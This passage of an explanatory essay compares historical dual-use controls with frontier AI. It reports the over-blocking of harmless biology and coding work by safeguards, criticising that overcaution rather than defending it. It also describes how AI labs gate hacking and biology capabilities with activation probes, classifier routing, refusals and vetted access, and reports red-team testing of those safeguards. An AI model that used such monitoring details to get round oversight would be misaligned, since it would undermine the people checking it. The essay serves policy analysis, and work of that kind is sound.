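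1. A probe monitors the model's activations in every conversation and flags any that seem related to hacking.
2. A separate language model examines the flagged conversations and, taking the probe's result into account, decides which to block.
3. In most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead.

Fable therefore performs nearly the same as the older model on hacking tasks. This resembles the degraded civilian GPS signal, except that every civilian got that signal, whatever their purpose, while a classifier can block one conversation and allow another.

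The restricted capability is substantial. In one test, models tried to write exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of software) for known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the success rate against a real user would be lower.

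Two outside companies hired by Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 more than 13,000 requests in total to test these safeguards. Neither obtained a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Anthropic describes getting past the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

At launch, only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company had enrolled the first life scientists in an access programme developed with the US government, and planned to add the model to a similar programme for security specialists. Business customers could also use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest fixes. This product restricts the model by purpose, because its customers get the stronger model only for defence.

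OpenAI drew a similar line for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra was trying to exploit known flaws when it found and used two that nobody had reported.

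OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but at first limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. Other defenders would get those functions later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The public version relies partly on refusals. In OpenAI's own test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to deal with the rest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high risk than from other users.

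Tiered access requires a company to decide whom to trust, which was also a problem with the plan to share the full H5N1 papers privately. A company can later revoke access by closing an account, which a journal cannot do once someone has read a paper. But as with key escrow, a thief who steals a trusted user's credentials gets that user's access. The restriction also matters only until an open-weight model gains the same ability, which has recently taken months.

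### Why hacking is harder to separate than biology

Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 100 characters but never checks how long the name is. A longer name can overwrite other data and crash the program. A programmer who wants to fix this mistake and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to find it first, which takes the same skills and information.

The next step differs, since the programmer adds a check on the length and the attacker works out how to gain control. But defenders sometimes need exploits too, as a security tester may write one to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix at once.

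Anthropic tries to separate defenders from attackers by the kind of code they search for flaws. Fable 5.1 will search source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but its safeguards block searches of compiled programs, the version that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code for their software, while attackers often do not. The kind of code someone searches is therefore a reasonable clue to their purpose, but far from proof. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

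The case for allowing the search for flaws while blocking exploits is stronger. In an Anthropic test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7 per cent of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4 per cent. But Mythos 5.1 earned the top score, for taking control of a program, on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic therefore gives attackers little extra help by letting the public find flaws with Mythos 5.1, the newer model, while blocking its use for exploits, where it is clearly ahead.

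Dangerous biological knowledge has fewer ordinary uses than hacking skill. Programmers and lawyers never need to know how a particular virus could spread more easily, so a developer can delete most documents on the subject from the training data without making the model worse at their work. Hacking depends heavily on the ability to read and write code, which is one of the main reasons people pay for these models. A developer could delete hacking manuals, but a model that understands programs well might still find their flaws.

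The GRAM experiments may not contradict this, even though deleting the cybersecurity module worked about as well as filtering. They showed only that the model became worse at predicting text about cybersecurity. Nobody tested whether it could still find a flaw by reasoning about a program.

Harmful and useful capabilities in biology may also become harder to separate as models improve. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Filtering can remove specific knowledge, such as information about known weapons. But developing a new weapon would require more general research ability, which also makes a model useful for medicine.

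Mythos 5.1 already has some of this ability. Anthropic had it design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs, and outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. Deleting documents about weapons would not remove this skill, and deleting enough biology to remove it would make the model useless for drug design. Restricting advanced biology to vetted users keeps the model useful for drug design, but excludes researchers who have not been approved.

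### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic released an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 with conservative safeguards that it acknowledged would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Researchers still objected when they learned that an older model was answering some questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

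Some unnecessary interruptions are hard to avoid because, as with the scanning of private messages, harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would stop 99 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. A company can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging, but then it will miss more harmful conversations.

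On 7 August Anthropic changed the safeguards so that biology questions went to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives questions about laboratory results and symptoms as examples of what users could now ask more freely. The change implies that most of the earlier switches to the weaker model were unnecessary by Anthropic's own standard.

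Anthropic expected the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 to intervene about 60 per cent less often for programmers using its coding tool. Part of the improvement came from allowing searches for flaws in source code. The safeguards still interrupt harmless work more often than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider margin of safety for a more capable model. Questions about life sciences research still go to other models, so users get a weaker answer, which is less frustrating than a refusal but may not be enough for a difficult research problem.

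OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Besides blocking hacking, they monitor for unauthorised actions by the model, and they can interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be asked to review an action before the task continues, but for customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops.

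These interruptions can also weaken defence, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it during an attack. Tiered access can prevent this only if defenders have approval before an attack starts. Hospitals and banks outside the United States, which criminals also attack, could not get approval for Mythos 5.1 at launch. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to partners abroad.

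Mistakes in a classifier are easier to correct than mistakes in the training data. Anthropic removed most of Fable 5's unnecessary biology interruptions within about two months by adjusting the safeguards around the model. A virologist who needs better predictions about human viruses than Evo 2 gives, however, has to train it further or find another model.

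## Why some lines held longer than others

Some of the lines in the eight cases gave way within months, while others have held for decades.

| Case | Dividing line | Clock used | How long it held | What broke it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Knowledge | First American test to first Soviet test | 4 years (hydrogen bomb: 1 year) | Espionage and independent work | Only nine states have the bomb |
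| Nuclear power and weapons | Materials and activities, later purpose | Non-Proliferation Treaty taking effect to now | 56 years so far, in countries that only run reactors | Elsewhere: India's plutonium, Khan's theft, Iran's enrichment | About two dozen countries with nuclear electricity and no bomb |
| Cryptography | Knowledge | Secret discovery to open publication | 3 years (public-key encryption), 16 years (an attack on ciphers) | Rediscovery by academics | Neither secret |
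| Satellite navigation | Performance | Start of the degraded signal to the first public corrections, or to its end | 5 months near one station, 10 years officially | Correction stations | The encrypted military signal |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Purpose | Chemical treaty taking effect to now | 29 years so far, for large chemical stockpiles | Syria's chlorine; the Soviet biological programme | The chemical industry, without the declared stockpiles |
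| Armed drones and stealth | Performance (drones); stealth was only a military lead | First American armed drone to Chinese exports; first stealth flight to first Russian counterpart | 10 years; 32 years | Sellers outside the rules; Russian and Chinese investment | A lead in the most advanced types |
| Frontier AI models | Knowledge (private weights) and users (chips) | Best closed model to an open-weight equal | 3 to 7 months in 2026 | Published weights, distillation, independent work | A short lead at the frontier |
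| Capabilities inside an AI model | Knowledge and users | Release of Claude Mythos 5.1 to now | 3 months so far | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Rivals got the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb and public-key encryption within the five years that von Neumann allowed for secrecy. Developers of open-weight models have usually matched closed models in less than a year. But IBM's method of attacking ciphers and the Soviet biological weapons programme each stayed secret for about sixteen years.

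Von Neumann's estimate that separations would last about a decade fits the record less well. Armed drones took about ten years to spread beyond the United States, Britain and Israel. But limits on encryption and GPS accuracy failed in practice long before the U.S. government lifted them, and the nuclear and chemical treaties have lasted much longer than a decade.

Lines around materials and purposes have therefore generally held up better than lines around knowledge and performance. But the type of line can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union violated the biological treaty from the start, even though that treaty has nearly the same purpose test as the chemical one.

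### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer an explanation based on what governments must see, and reveal, to check compliance with an agreement. They point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone does not prevent agreement. They wanted to know which kinds of dual use do.

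Their first variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It has four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: a battleship's guns and armour are visible, but a microbe looks the same in a vaccine plant and a weapons laboratory.
- Development: the military and civilian versions may come from the same equipment and processes or from different ones.
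- Deployment: an army may keep its version in different places from civilians, or operate it differently.
- Speed of conversion: the longer it takes to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

The second variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors can learn beyond what they came to check. Inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but those in a drone factory might learn about other military drones, commercial trade secrets and potential targets in a war.

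Governments need more inspection when distinguishability is low, and inspection is more dangerous to accept when integration is high. The table shows the number of cases in which governments reached an agreement for each of the four combinations.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles. Long-range missiles after 1970. Agreement in 2 of 2 cases | Inspection is necessary but tolerable. Nuclear technology, chemical weapons. Agreement in 3 of 6 |
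| **Many uses** | Inspection is risky but mostly unnecessary. Warships, aircraft. Agreement in 16 of 16 | The "dead zone", where inspection is both necessary and intolerable. Cyber weapons, drones since 2006. Agreement in 1 of 5 |

The cases come from a data set of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these changed category over time, so there are 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of them, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

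The best evidence comes from technologies that moved between categories, because much else stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

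Satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate into harmful and useful kinds. Early ones had few uses and were easy to identify, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American space systems.

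Some of the other evidence is weaker. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the dead zone, but the data set records no attempt to limit them, and governments may never have wanted to. Vaynman and Volpe also did their own scoring and chose the years in which each technology changed category, although they published their criteria.

A more basic limit is that the theory explains only whether governments can agree to restrict a weapon, not how long the agreement lasts or how fast the technology spreads. Warships are easy to distinguish from civilian ships, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors. But Japan withdrew, and the limits on battleship numbers lapsed at the end of 1936. Stealth spread slowly without any treaty. The data set leaves out stealth and cryptology because neither is a weapon or carries one.

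### Scarce materials

The scarcity of fissile material explains the nuclear cases well, because someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. No similarly scarce material limited the spread of public-key encryption or the use of the civilian GPS signal.

But a line can also last when the material is plentiful, as the chemical treaty shows. And scarcity can fade, since centrifuges made enriched uranium easier to produce in secret and the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

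If a key to the encrypted GPS signal leaks, the US military can restrict access again by changing the key. Nobody can regain control of a bomb design or a model's weights that way once they have leaked.

### Tacit knowledge and a laboratory trial

A lack of skills slowed the builders of copied atomic bombs, and probably slowed China's and Russia's stealth programmes even more. Whether AI can now supply such skills matters especially in biology, where materials are cheaper and a small team could do great harm.

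*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

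The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The models seem to have given some help along the way. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across all the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the others got that far. In an analysis designed after the trial, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean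 AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The details also complicate the idea that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Growing cells takes sterile technique and visual judgment, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show movements that are hard to describe. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it. These were errors in explicit knowledge, which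 later models may be less likely to make.

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer than with work in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast suggests that good answers do not guarantee good laboratory work. But Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 in their laboratory trial, and they warn against treating their results as a worst case. They also provided the laboratory and materials, so the trial can't show whether a novice could have obtained those.

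The need for tacit knowledge therefore seems only to delay determined states. It did not limit the spread of public-key encryption, because a mathematician could use the method from a published description.

### Commercial demand

Lines tend to fail when ordinary customers want the restricted technology. Online shops wanted strong encryption, surveyors wanted accurate positioning, and farmers wanted cheap drones.

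Lines that hinder few customers have often lasted. A power company can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant, and a waterworks does not need chlorine shells. The speed limits on GPS receivers have also lasted.

Sales to civilians also fund improvements that make a technology cheaper. Vaynman and Volpe note that technologies developed for the market tend to cost less than those developed for armed forces, because companies compete on price. Small drones became cheaper this way, but stealth aircraft, which have no civilian customers, did not.

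The atomic bomb is the main exception, since no company wanted to buy one but Stalin's demand was enough.

### The number of capable rivals

A secret is harder to keep when more rivals are capable of discovering it. Suppose every capable group has a 5 per cent chance each year of discovering and publishing it. The secret's chance of surviving five years falls from 77 per cent with one group (0.95⁵) to 8 per cent with ten (0.95⁵⁰). Real groups are not independent, since they learn from one another and may work on a problem because others do, but additional groups still make the secret less likely to last.

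This fits the difference between public-key encryption and IBM's method of attacking ciphers, which few outsiders were looking for. It also fits AI, where many companies can train strong models and any of them can publish its weights. Nuclear material is different, because a second country's uranium plant does not help a third country get one unless somebody like Khan sells it the parts.

But capability matters only if a government wants to use it. Dozens of countries could make mustard gas or sarin, and very few do, so the number of countries able to make these weapons is a poor predictor of how long the chemical ban will last.

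These four explanations overlap, and eight cases are too few to measure the effect of each one separately. Scarce materials and low commercial demand for the dangerous part seem to matter most. The separation between nuclear power and weapons benefits from both, since weapons material is hard to make and most customers for nuclear power don't need to make it. Encryption required no scarce materials and customers wanted it, and its export controls failed. The materials for chemical weapons were not scarce, but customers did not want the weapons and most governments had little use for them.

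### Secrets that never entered the record

Secrets that nobody has yet uncovered could change the average considerably. Suppose that of ten secrets, six come out after an average of four years and four are still secret after 25. A historian who knows only about the six will conclude that secrets last four years on average. The average for all ten is at least 12.4 years.

Rivals who discover a secret and keep quiet cause the opposite error, and nobody knows which error is larger. The eight cases are also biased because they were chosen to include both successes and failures, so they can help explain why lines fail but not what proportion of them do.

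Greek fire is the best-known example of a secret that was kept even after its holder could no longer use it. It was a burning liquid that the Byzantine (eastern Roman) navy sprayed at enemy ships through a metal tube. Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, calls it "the only truly secret weapon of the ancient and medieval world". Charles (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, dates its use at sea from about 673 to at least the 1180s, a period more than a hundred times as long as von Neumann's half decade.

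The Byzantine emperors took the secrecy of Greek fire seriously. In a tenth-century manual, Constantine VII claimed that an angel had revealed the weapon and that God had burned to death a governor who betrayed it. Nobody today knows the exact recipe, but in 2002 a team led by the historian John Haldon made a plausible version from light crude oil, perhaps like the oil the Byzantines collected near the Black Sea.

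But secrecy may be only part of the explanation. In 814 the Bulgarians captured 36 of the tubes and some of the liquid, and apparently could not use them. The weapon also needed a method of heating and pumping the liquid, special ships and trained crews, and the Byzantines reportedly kept people who knew one part from learning the others. The right oil may also have been hard to get. Charles suggests the Byzantines stopped using Greek fire either because they forgot how to project it or because they lost the territory that supplied the oil. If so, the weapon disappeared for the same reasons that had made it hard to copy, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi think nuclear weapons might.

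### Could a treaty control AI?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect insurmountable obstacles to controlling its military uses. Military and civilian AI are hard to distinguish on all four attributes: the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, developers train both versions in the same way, both run in similar data centres, and conversion may take only a new set of instructions. AI is also spreading through armies and economies, so a government that let inspectors examine its models might expose many other systems.

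Of the other conditions that helped lines hold, AI clearly has only one, the scarcity of advanced chips. But customers want the most capable models, many companies can build good models, and skilled staff move between those companies.

The forecast is still less certain than it sounds, because Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons from their data, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of much the same kind. They acknowledge that governments often had little to gain from limiting the excluded technologies. If governments came to fear advanced AI as they fear nuclear war, they might accept inspections that they would refuse for drones.

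The theory also assumes that an agreement has to separate military from civilian uses. Some proposals avoid this by limiting the largest training runs, whoever carries them out and for whatever purpose. Inspectors would then need to know only how much computing a developer used. Such a treaty might work like this:

1. Governments record who buys advanced chips, starting with the few factories that make them.
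2. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and inspectors count them.
3. Developers report any training run above an agreed size and seek permission for it.
4. Inspectors check the reports. Researchers have proposed having chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors can rerun short sections and confirm that the reported run really took place.

Counting chips reveals much less than reading a model's weights, so this partly solves the problem of disclosure. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But the treaty would restrict medical research along with weapons, which is the outcome that separation is supposed to avoid. The treaty would also do nothing about models whose weights are already public.

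As with the American chip rule, the limit would also have to keep falling. Suppose a treaty allowed runs of up to 100 trillion trillion operations and efficiency tripled every year. After four years, the limit would have to drop to about 1.2 trillion trillion to keep blocking the same capability. That is about a fifth of the estimated computing that went into Kimi K2.5, and far more companies could afford a run of that size. Inspectors would have more sites to find each year, and smaller ones. The treaty would also need a way to lower its limit quickly, which the missile regime lacks.

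Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour by watching for harmful actions, instead of restricting who has the technology. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents took a small step of this kind by agreeing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required no inspections, but neither government can check whether the other is complying.

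Bans on particular uses work best when a violation leaves evidence. Laboratories can find tear gas in the soil of a trench, but a bomb crater does not show whether a person or a program chose the target. As Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, under such bans governments can also respond only after the damage is done. They might accept that risk for a single illegal drone strike, but not for an engineered pandemic.

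Von Neumann thought only a world authority could enforce bans like these. The nuclear and chemical treaties have achieved a good deal with much weaker authorities. They have also failed in the cases where he would have expected it, when a powerful government violated them or protected a violator.

An agreement on the largest training runs could begin with very few governments, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. The American and Chinese governments also have the most to gain from cheating. Each would need to be confident of detecting a secret data centre before it gave the other a useful lead, which in 2026 is a matter of months.
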